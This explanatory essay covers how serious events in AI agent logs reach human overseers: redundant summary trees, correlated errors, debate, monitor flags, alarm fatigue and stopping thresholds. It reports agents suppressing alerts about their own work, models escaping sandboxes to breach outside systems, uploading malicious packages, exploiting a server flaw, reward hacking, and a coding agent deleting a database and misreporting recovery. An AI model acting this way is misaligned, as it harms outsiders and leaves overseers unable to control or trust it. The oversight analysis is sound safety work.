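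Two trees that share a form can also miss the same events. If the form has no category for an agent that recruits other agents, for example, both summarizers may leave the event out. An "other" category helps. Anthropic took a similar approach when it told its summarizer to flag harms that fit none of its definitions.

### The chance that both trees lose the same item

Suppose each tree loses a given serious item with probability *q*. If the losses are independent, both trees lose it with probability *q*². The correlation between the losses, ρ, measures how far the true figure exceeds this, on a scale where 0 means independence and 1 means that the trees always lose the same items:

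ρ = (P(both lose it) − *q*²) / (*q*(1 − *q*))

Rearranging gives

P(both lose it) = *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*)

In the 10,000-record example, one tree loses 18.5% of serious items. The table shows the average outcome for 100 serious items, which would take ten reporting periods to accumulate.

| Correlation between losses | In both reports | In only one | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.3 | 30.2 | 3.4 |
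| 0.25 | 70.1 | 22.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 73.9 | 15.1 | 11.0 |
| 1 | 81.5 | 0 | 18.5 |

Two trees lose 3.4% of serious items if their losses are independent and 11% if the correlation is 0.5. As the correlation rises, the two reports disagree less often and more serious items are missing from both. A company that chose the pair of trees that agreed most often would therefore choose the pair that loses the largest share of serious items.

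Agreement between the two trees is evidence against a shared omission only if the company already knows that the correlation is low. An item that both trees lose looks the same as the thousands of records that contain nothing serious. Estimating the number of missing items from the overlap, as is done when two reviewers read the same records, doesn't help either. In the row for a correlation of 0.5, that method would give an estimate of about one item missing from both reports, when the true number is 11.

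The company therefore still needs to audit a random sample of the cases on which the trees agree, especially the records that neither report mentions. But even if auditors read 299 records and found nothing serious, almost 100 serious records could remain, so the company should also plant serious records and count how many are missing from both reports. If 11 out of 100 are missing, the 95% interval for the share missing from both is about 6% to 19%, which excludes the 3.4% expected if the trees missed records independently.

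Adding a third tree cuts the joint loss from 3.4% to 0.6% if the losses are independent. If the losses have a correlation of 0.5, the benefit depends on why they are correlated. In a standard model where items vary smoothly in difficulty, the joint loss falls from 11% to 8%. If there are instead some items that no system recognizes, and the trees lose the others independently, it falls only to about 10%.

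With three trees, the company should not follow a majority vote. Voting suits programs that must produce a single answer, but here it would discard any serious item that only one tree reported. If losses are independent, a majority vote would lose 9% of serious items, while only 0.6% would be missing from all three reports.

The company could also compare the trees at every level. If a reviewer restores each item that only one tree dropped before the next round of summaries begins, two independent trees lose 1% of serious items. If the trees' omissions have a correlation of 0.5 at each step, the loss is about 10%, because the reviewer can't restore items that both summarizers dropped.

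### Following a disagreement down one branch

Suppose tree A's report lists a deleted database and tree B's does not. The reviewer can check A's entry by following its citations down four steps to the raw record, reading three short summaries and one raw record instead of rereading all 10,000 records. With a million records, this would take six steps.

If the raw record shows no deletion, A's entry is false. If it shows one, B lost the item, and the reviewer can read the three summaries above that record in B's tree to see which step dropped it.

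The total effort depends on the number of disagreements. If 1% of summaries introduce a false item, as in the earlier example, each top report contains nearly ten false items. With independent errors, the reports would differ on 19 false items and three real ones. Resolving all 22 disagreements means reading 66 summaries and 22 raw records, plus about nine summaries to find where the three real items disappeared. Most of this work rules out false items, which a person at the top with only one report could not easily tell from real ones.

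Comparing lists of record numbers is more reliable than comparing totals. If A missed one deletion and invented another, the two reports could give the same total while disagreeing about two records. Comparing the lists would show both disagreements, even though the trees group the records differently and share no branches.

### Refereed delegation of computation

Computer scientists use a similar descent to check work they delegate to machines they don't trust. In *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011), a client gives the same computation to several servers. The client is guaranteed to find the correct answer if at least one server is honest, and the number of rounds of questions grows only logarithmically with the computation's length.

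*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works. If two servers start from the same state and finish in different ones, they must have first diverged at some step. Each server commits to its intermediate states by sending hashes of them. The referee compares the hashes at the halfway point. If they match, the servers diverged later; otherwise, earlier. Repeating this on the remaining half narrows a computation of 10,000 steps to a single step in about 14 rounds, and the referee recomputes only that step.

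The comparison requires honest servers to produce identical results. Their results can still differ, because different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that enforces a fixed order, which added about 60% overhead to running or training a small language model. Two honest summarizers will almost never write the same text, so summaries have to be compared by their common fields instead of by hashes.

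A more basic difference is that the honest server in refereed delegation is right about every step, while an honest summary tree still makes mistakes, so reviewers have to read more. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses the honest party's reliability to help a learner choose the better of two AI models when checking a correct answer takes a lot of resources. In the simplest version, two competing helpers report the models' predictions and the correct answers. If the helpers disagree, the learner checks one disputed value, then accepts everything from the helper that was right about it. With summary trees, a reviewer who finds that tree A was right about one record has learned little about the next, and has to check each disagreement separately.

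### AI safety via debate

Debate applies the same idea to AI systems that may know more than the person judging them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI agents argue before a human judge, with each trying to win.

One of their examples is counting the primes up to some very large number. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for its lower half. If her overall total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without counting the primes.

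Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The judge needs to do only quick checks. Whether debate works with real models and people depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an open empirical question.

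"AI Safety via Debate" describes a small experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge, a separate model, saw only the pixels they revealed during the debate. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge identified 59.4% of digits correctly. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit beforehand, and 74.4% if it did not. This difference is another reason to lock both summary reports before comparing them.

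Later work reduced what debate requires of the debaters and the judge. The 2018 theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if it can use only efficient strategies. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculate how much the judge has to read. In their method, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's location, claimed output and two inputs, which come to about 23 bits for a circuit of a million gates.

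A second system could challenge a summary tree in the same way. The first system submits all 1,111 summaries, and the challenger names one that doesn't follow from its sources. The reviewer then reads that summary and its ten sources, without working down through the other layers.

If a circuit's output is wrong, at least one gate must be wrong. Faults in a summary tree can be harder to locate because summaries are allowed to leave things out. "Disabled a failing test" can become "adjusted the test configuration" and then "routine maintenance" without any single step being clearly unacceptable. With a firm rule, such as listing every disabled test at every level, each loss could be traced to a step that broke the rule.

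These methods assume that at least one party is honest and able to find the fault. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that if every server is dishonest, their referee will accept a wrong result. Irving and colleagues add that the evidence must be genuine, since debating a coin flip is useless if the result is never revealed. An honest summarizer that can't recognize a harm won't raise it, so it is no more useful in a dispute about that harm than a dishonest one. For two summary trees, the joint loss is the chance that this assumption fails for a given serious item, so the case for a second tree depends on how correlated the two trees' losses are.

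### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

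Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Using two universities did not prevent shared failures. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 tests, and one of the California programs failed all of those tests too. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, some programmers forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, leading different people to make the same mistakes there.

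The published counts also show that redundancy helped. On average, a Virginia program failed on 433 tests in a million and a California program on 837, while a pair with one program from each university failed together on about 11. That joint failure rate is 30 times what independence predicts, but still far lower than the failure rate of either program alone. In the formula above, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.02.

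When two summary trees are each reliable, a small correlation between their failures can greatly increase how often both fail. If each tree loses a fraction *q* of serious items, independent trees both lose *q*² of them, while trees whose failures have correlation ρ both lose about ρ*q* when *q* is small. For example, if each tree lost 1% of serious items, both would lose 0.01% of them if their failures were independent, but about 0.5% at a correlation of 0.5, which is 50 times as much.

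Supporters of multi-version programming disputed the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about the work. The original conclusion was only that independence did not hold for this problem, and that other programs might behave differently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need. A company with two summary trees would have a similar problem. To show that the trees jointly lose fewer than 0.01% of serious items, it would have to plant about 30,000 such items and find every one in at least one of the reports.

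### Shared errors in language models

Language models share errors even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models, mostly through their answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. If two summary trees shared an error in this way, both reports would give the same false account, and comparing them would show no disagreement.

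Models from the same company made more similar errors, and more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Buying models from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

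Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just by being right, so the measure is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. They compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes. Question difficulty did not explain much of this, and using models with a different internal architecture may not be enough to avoid it.

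Three papers from 2026 measure the correlation between AI judges' errors, which is closer to the input the formula requires. The last column below applies their figures to the example, where one tree loses 18.5% of serious items.

| Models compared | Correlation between errors | Loss if two trees had this correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 0.24 | 7.1% |
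| Two judges that differ only in training seed, same paper | 0.36–0.39 | 8.9–9.3% |
| Different model families, *SynthAVE* (2026) | 0.34 | 8.6% |
| Same model family, same paper | 0.53 | 11.4% |
| Nine judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 0.39 | 9.3% |

At these correlations, a second tree would recover about 40% to 60% of the items that the first lost. If the losses were independent, it would recover 81%. The figures are only a rough guide because they come from models that gave short verdicts, not from summarizers deciding what to leave out of a long log. Goel and colleagues note that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure this kind of similarity in free text.

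The papers also show that large panels add little. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect, as for records under one summary, gives the equivalent number of independent judges. The nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, although the panel still outperformed every individual judge.

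### Designing trees to fail differently

Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers look for failures that redundant parts share and change the designs to remove them, and suggest that software may need an equivalent. A company could make its summary trees more independent in a similar way, by examining what tree A loses and building tree B to look for it. If A tends to accept an agent's own account of its work, B could ignore that account and start from a list of every command that deleted, sent or paid for something, which ordinary software can extract from the log.

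Simpler changes have had modest results. In *SynthAVE*, using a new model family helped much more than writing a new prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. These changes varied the judges without targeting particular errors they shared, so the results don't show how well deliberate design would work. Deliberate design may also involve a trade-off, since Goel and colleagues say that how to make a model less similar to others without reducing its abilities is an open problem.

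Some loss of ability may be acceptable. When the trees have different loss rates, *q*₁ and *q*₂, the formula becomes

P(both lose it) = *q*₁*q*₂ + ρ√(*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)*q*₂(1 − *q*₂))

Suppose tree A loses 18.5% of serious items and the company can pair it with one of two other trees. The first also loses 18.5%, and its losses have a correlation of 0.5 with A's. The second loses 30%, but the correlation is 0.1. Since a pair loses an item only when both trees lose it, the first pairing would lose 11% of serious items and the second 7.3%. The company should therefore test A and every candidate on the same planted serious records and choose the candidate that misses the fewest of the records A missed, even if another candidate misses fewer overall.

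## Flags that go straight to the top

A second summary tree has as many layers as the first, so a serious item can be dropped at just as many points. A direct flag skips the layers. A monitor, which can be an AI model or ordinary software, reads each raw record and alerts the person at the top to any that look serious, with a link to the record. The chance that a serious item reaches that person depends on the monitor's sensitivity, not on the number of layers.

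In the running example, four steps of summarizing deliver 81% of serious items, while a monitor with 90% sensitivity delivers 90%. With both, the person at the top misses an item only if the summaries omit it and the monitor fails to flag it. If those failures are independent, both occur for 19% × 10%, or about 2%, of serious items, so about 98% get through. The last column below uses the correlation formula for two trees with different loss rates.

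| Raw records | Summary steps | Summaries alone | Flags alone | Both, independent failures | Both, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 90% | 90% | 99% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 81% | 90% | 98% | 92% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 74% | 90% | 97% | 91% |

Blind spots shared by the two channels lose more serious items than extra layers do. If the channels fail independently, together they deliver 97% of serious items even after six steps, but if their failures have a correlation of 0.5, they deliver only 95% after two. The monitor should therefore read raw records instead of first-level summaries, and preferably use a different model from the summarizer.

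Flags also can't replace summaries, because a monitor that reads one record at a time would miss a click farm.

One Anthropic test result bears on the 90%. According to MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026), the company replayed its routine training monitors over a run in which a model called Hacker-Opus had exploited flaws in its training tasks to earn rewards. Among exploited tasks where the model cheated at least 1% of the time, the monitors flagged 97% as significant or severe. But the cheating was explicit in Hacker-Opus's written reasoning, and a task that the model attempts many times presumably gives a monitor many chances to detect it. Cheating would be much harder to catch in a single session where the agent leaves no written account of what it is doing.

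### The Challenger launch decision

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that a joint in one of the booster rockets had failed to seal. It also examined how NASA had decided to launch.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended against launching. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints had never flown below 53°F, and the forecast was much colder. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who supervised the booster work, challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers took a break to confer, overruled their engineers and told Marshall they supported the launch.

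Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, and his superior Stanley Reinartz then spoke by phone with Arnold Aldrich, who managed the Shuttle program one level above them. They discussed ice at the launch pad and the ships waiting to recover the boosters, but not the O-rings. Mulloy testified that he considered the O-rings an issue for his own level and that it had been resolved there.

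The Rogers Commission found that the officials who decided to launch did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched had they known all the facts. In the terms used here, the engineers' sensitivity was good, but their warning did not get past the middle layers. The Commission recommended a safety office that would report directly to NASA's Administrator and be independent of the programs it checked, an organizational version of a direct flag.

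The Commission was explaining a disaster, so it had no reason to count how many other warnings senior officials would have received if they had been sent every disputed engineering concern. The case shows that middle layers can stop a correct warning, but it doesn't show how many incorrect ones they also stop.

The engineers' evidence could also have been more persuasive. The discussion that evening focused on flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. When the Commission added the flights without damage, the link to temperature became clear. Damage had occurred on 3 of 20 flights with the joint at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below. A flag is easier to judge if it includes ordinary cases for comparison. An alert that an agent deleted 4,000 files is more useful if it adds that agents doing the same job usually delete about ten.

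### More flags than one person can read

Suppose the monitor also flags 1% of harmless records. Of the 10,000 records, 9,990 are harmless, so the person at the top receives about 100 false alarms along with the nine real flags, for a total of 109. If they have time to read only 50 and take them in arbitrary order, they will see about four of the real ones. The flags then deliver 41% of serious records instead of 90%, which is half as many as the summaries deliver.

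The problem grows with the number of records. With a million records and the same rates, the monitor sends about 10,890 flags, of which 900 are real. A person who reads 50 of them still sees about four of the 1,000 serious records. Flags avoid the loss that comes from many layers, but there can be too many for a person to read, which is the problem summaries were meant to solve.

A less sensitive monitor can bring more serious records to a person's attention. If the company sets a stricter threshold that catches only 70% of serious records but flags only 0.2% of harmless ones, the person receives 27 flags, seven of them real, and can read them all. The best threshold depends on how many flags people can read, so a company should decide that number before it tunes the monitor.

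Even a perfect monitor could send too many flags if the company defines "serious" too broadly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. If the 10,000 records were similar, they would contain about 200 cases of each behaviour, so the monitor would send up to 400 flags even with no false alarms. Someone has to decide which of these the person at the top needs to see and which a team leader can handle.

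Intent is a poor basis for deciding which flags go straight to the top. Google DeepMind ran a prototype monitor over about a million coding-agent tasks, and Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overzealous agents, with no adversarial intent. But a database deleted through a misunderstanding is still lost, and a company that counted such flags as false alarms might tune its monitor to ignore them.

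### Alarm fatigue

The calculation also assumes that the person recognizes every real flag they open. The chance that a serious record gets a proper response is closer to

monitor's sensitivity × share of flags read × reader's sensitivity

In the browser-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants recognized 54% of wrong answers. At that rate, the chance in the example falls to 90% × 46% × 54%, or about 22%. The reader's sensitivity may also drop as false alarms accumulate, an effect hospital staff call alarm fatigue.

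Drew and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from bedside monitors for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced over 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. The researchers reviewed 12,671 alarms that signaled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false, close to the 92% of flags that were false in the example.

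That study counted alarms but did not measure how they changed anyone's behaviour. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) measured how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to software reminders. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a visit. Some of this may have been good judgment, since patients who trigger many reminders often have more urgent problems than the ones the reminders cover. But a person probably gives the fortieth flag of the day less attention than the first.

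Computer security is closer to agent monitoring, though the evidence is weaker. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) write that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. They cite a burnout rate of 71% among such staff, but burnout has many causes, and the rate doesn't measure how many alerts analysts miss because of it. They add that flags about agents can require more expertise. If a bank's agent rejects a customer, the reviewer has to decide whether the rejection was defensible or discriminatory, and someone trained only to sort alerts may be unable to tell.

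Producing the flags is becoming easy by comparison. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computation required by one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on what that check flagged. A company that makes flags easier to produce without adding readers will mostly lengthen the queue of flags waiting to be read.

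### Ranking and severity levels

The usual remedy is to have another AI system sort the flags. Suppose it reads all 109 and keeps 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones. About 28 remain, eight of them real, and the person at the top can read every one. Eight is twice as many real flags as that person would find by reading 50 at random. But the chance that a real problem reaches the top is now 90% × 90%, or 81%, the same as for the four-step summary tree. Each added stage that can discard a flag lowers this chance, just as another layer of summaries would.

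Sorting the flags without discarding any reduces the damage. The person reads the 28 that the sorter ranks highest, then uses the remaining time to read 22 of the others. This recovers only a few of the real flags that the sorter misjudged. If the 22 are chosen at random, the person can also use them to estimate how often the sorter makes such mistakes.

The order of flags should depend on possible harm as well as probability. A flag with a 50% chance of being a $1,000 problem has an expected cost of $500, while one with a 2% chance of being a $1 million problem has an expected cost of $20,000 and should come first. As with sampling weights, the estimate of harm should be based on what the agent had permission to do.

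Severity levels are a coarser way to rank flags, and they let a company set a response time for each level. AI News describes an OpenAI system in which GPT-5.4 Thinking read the full record of each agent session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. The system assigned a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end and alerted safety and security staff to possible anomalies. Severity levels are less useful if too many flags get the highest one. A company can limit the top level to what people can read immediately, such as the ten worst flags each day.

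The system that OpenAI described in October 2026 has more stages. After the activation probes and the AI reviewer, an investigative agent examines whatever the reviewer flags. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the agent can check the purpose of an evaluation, reconstruct what happened across several transcripts and run code in an isolated environment to test the evidence. OpenAI uses separate investigators for security incidents and for misalignment. This step should remove many false alarms and give the human responder a better account of the remaining flags. However, if each of three stages forwarded 95% of the real cases it received, only about 86% would reach a person.

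### Anthropic's 50 escalations a week

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how flags about its internal research and engineering agents reach people. According to Mint, about 30,000 of these agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system that reads their transcripts afterwards flagged roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week went to people.

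Business Today gives the flag rate as one to two transcripts per 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 flags a week would mean the system read 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share passed on from the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| Read by the monitoring system | 50–100 million (implied) | |
| Flagged for further automated review | About 100,000 | 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000 |
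| Escalated to people | About 50 | 1 in 2,000 |

People therefore see one in every one to two million transcripts. Anthropic's August Risk Report gave the same weekly number for an earlier period, which suggests the number depends on how much people can read, not on how many serious cases there are. It may still be enough if the automated review is good, but the published figures don't include how many of the 50 were real problems, or how many of the other 99,950 were.

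If reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged transcripts and found no serious problems, the rule of three would let them conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of unflagged transcripts contained one. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, 0.1% is still 50,000 to 100,000 transcripts. To show with the same confidence that no more than 50 a week went unflagged, reviewers would need to read three to six million transcripts without finding a serious problem. At the current pace of 50 a week, even the first 3,000 would take more than a year.

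It would be better to start by sampling the flagged transcripts that nobody escalated. There are only 100,000 of these a week, so if reviewers read the same 3,000 and found no serious cases, they could put the upper limit for the group at about 100 a week. Serious cases are presumably also more common in this group, so reviewers would be more likely to find some. This would test the automated review but not the monitor that decides what to flag.

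All these figures come from Anthropic itself. The company plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor measurements like these. Results from planted cases would be a useful addition, because they would show how often a serious transcript passes both automated stages and reaches one of the 50 places.

### Flags that arrive too late

A flag is most useful while someone can still act on it. In September 2026, an OpenAI model reached the live internet during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still running.

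OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them), more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after that attack, so a good result on the same attack was likely. The replay doesn't show how the monitors would perform on an unfamiliar attack.

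Even a 30-hour warning can be wasted if nobody is at work. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's alerts reach human responders only during working hours, except in the training of its most advanced models. An alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday would wait 63 hours for someone who starts at 9 a.m. on Monday. OpenAI has also turned off these alerts for internal Codex traffic. Diario TI lists false alarms among the limits the company acknowledges.

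Delays can also occur before a reviewer raises a flag. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's AI reviewer checks an internal Codex session at the end of each turn, or when the agent condenses its earlier work to make room for more. An agent that works for hours in one turn could therefore go unchecked for much of that time. OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

Queues cause longer delays. MINT Research reports that by the spring of 2026, new training tasks were arriving faster than Anthropic could vet them, and flagged cases were waiting for human review. Diario TI reports that METR's October review of Anthropic's August Risk Report found that human review lagged by days. A small shortage of readers is enough to cause this. If 60 flags arrive each day and people read 50 in order of arrival, the backlog reaches 300 after a month, and each new flag waits six days. Ranking the flags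 lets people read the worst cases first, but a serious flag with a low rank might never be read. To prevent this, a company can set a maximum waiting time and add readers or run fewer agents when a flag exceeds it.

### Who may raise a flag

Both the monitor and the agents should be able to send flags. An agent sometimes has information about a problem that no monitor could infer from its actions. If the uneasy Claude agent that wrote in the shared notebook had been able to send a flag, the researchers might have learned of the problem the same day instead of three days later. People should be able to send flags too, including the customer whose data an agent has deleted.

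An attacker could flood the channel. If planted text made agents raise 1,000 pointless flags, the total in the example would rise from 109 to 1,109, and someone reading 50 in arbitrary order would probably see none of the nine real ones. A separate quota for each source reduces this risk. If the person reads up to 30 flags from the monitor, 10 from agents and 10 from people, a flood from the agents can't displace flags from the monitor or from people. The company should still count the flags it has no time to read, because a sudden jump from one source is a reason to investigate.

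Flags can go to more than one recipient. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a page for developers who build products on the company's models, explains how a customer can route alerts about its project to a system that its own team runs. The customer can then learn of a problem without relying on the agent's report. The page also warns that an agent may have completed an action before monitoring identifies a concern, so an alert may come too late to prevent harm.

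### Who may silence one

It sometimes makes sense to silence flags. Suppose one badly written rule produces 80 of the 100 false alarms, along with three of the nine real flags. Muting the rule leaves 26 flags, so the person at the top can read them all and see six real ones, instead of the four they would see with all 109 coming in. The company should keep the muted flags, read a random few of them, and have the mute expire after a week or two so that somebody has to fix the rule or justify muting it again.

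The people or systems a flag concerns often have the most reason to silence it. At Marshall, the managers responsible for the boosters also decided whether anyone above them would hear about the O-rings. The same conflict of interest can arise with AI. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had suppressed alerts meant for people (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). An agent should therefore have no control over alerts about its own work. Staff between the monitor and the top may comment on a flag or dispute it, but they shouldn't be able to delete it.

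Flags can stop reaching reviewers without anyone intending it, as happened with Anthropic's contractor setting. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges while the setting kept flags from reviewers. People at the top see no flags whether somebody has switched off the channel or there is nothing to report.

Two checks can reveal when flags fail to arrive. The monitor can number its flags in order, so that a jump from 211 to 213 shows that one is missing. Numbering can't reveal that a monitor has stopped running, so the company should also plant a harmless test case every day and have software confirm that the resulting flag arrives. Anthropic's contractor flags were off for about eleven months. A daily test would have exposed the gap within a day, provided the test case passed through the same settings as the contractors' traffic.

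## Low-level monitors that can stop the work

An agent can submit a form or delete a file in about a second, so even a quick flag may reach a person after the damage is done. An interrupt avoids this delay because the monitor stops the work without waiting for a person.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later. The tip did little harm because the police department had flagged it as spam, but Anthropic found out too late to stop the model from sending it.

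In another case, a faster flag would have protected only some of the affected systems, while a check before the model acted could have protected all of them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour and 15 real systems downloaded it. If the downloads came at an even pace, four or five systems would already have downloaded the package before someone could remove it at 18 minutes.

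People also don't always act on the warnings they get. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their testing environments. The broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

### Blocking, pausing and ending

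The mildest interrupt blocks one action and lets the agent carry on. A mistaken block does little harm, because the agent can often finish the job another way. But after a correct block, the agent can also find another way to do the harmful thing. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, and Claude Mythos Preview got its result by exploiting a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server. Suppose a monitor recognizes 83% of harmful actions and an agent tries four routes to the same forbidden result. If the monitor's misses are independent, at least one attempt gets through 53% of the time. A monitor should therefore pause the whole run after a few blocks.

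Pausing the agent keeps its work intact so that a person can review it and let the agent continue. Everything that depends on the agent has to wait until then. Ending the run loses unfinished work, but it makes sense if the agent may have corrupted that work or if nobody can review it soon.

A badly timed stop can itself cause damage. If a monitor halts an agent halfway through moving a customer database, some customers' records may be missing from both the old copy and the new one. It's safer to stop before such a job begins, or at a point where the data are consistent.

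### The stopping threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the work will cause harm if it continues, *H* the harm that a stop would avert, and *C* the cost of a false stop, including delay, lost work and the reviewer's time. Stopping is a mistake only if no harm was coming, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Continuing has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Stopping is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

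*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If the harm is 1,000 times as bad as a false stop, the threshold for stopping is a 1/1,001 probability of harm, or about 0.1%. Of every 1,001 stops at that threshold, 1,000 are false. These stops still break even, because the 1,000 false ones together are as bad as the harm that the other one prevents. Stops at higher probabilities of harm are false less often.

*H* includes only the harm that the stop can still prevent. If an agent has already copied half of a company's passwords, stopping it protects only the other half, so the threshold is higher than it was before the copying began.

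*H* is small if people can undo an action, and *C* is small if they can undo a stop. The dollar amounts below are illustrative.

| Work in progress | Type of stop | Cost of a false stop | Harm averted | Stop if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that has saved versions | Block | $2 | $10 | 17% |
| Deleting a database that has a tested backup | Block | $20 | $2,000 | 1% |
| Deleting a database that has no backup | Block | $20 | $2 million | 0.001% |
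| Training a model that may have reached the internet | Pause for half an hour | $1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% |
| The same training run | End it and lose all progress | $500,000 | $1 million | 33% |

A backup raises the threshold for stopping the database deletion about a thousandfold, so a company that makes actions reversible needs far fewer stops. Anthropic relied on reversibility in February 2026, when it noticed signs that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training. It went back to a version saved before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training. Isolation also lowers *H*. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models with no live internet access, so a model that misbehaves in training should have fewer ways to hurt outsiders.

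An agent's own judgment of what is reversible isn't reliable. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Replit coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025 and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the opposite mistake in an evaluation where it was supposed to stop before submitting a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

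Very low thresholds are also hard to apply, because most monitors' scores are not true probabilities. To learn whether a score means a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of harm, a company needs to know how thousands of cases with that score turned out. In 3,000 cases, it would expect three harmful ones if the chance is 0.1%, and usually none if it is 0.01%.

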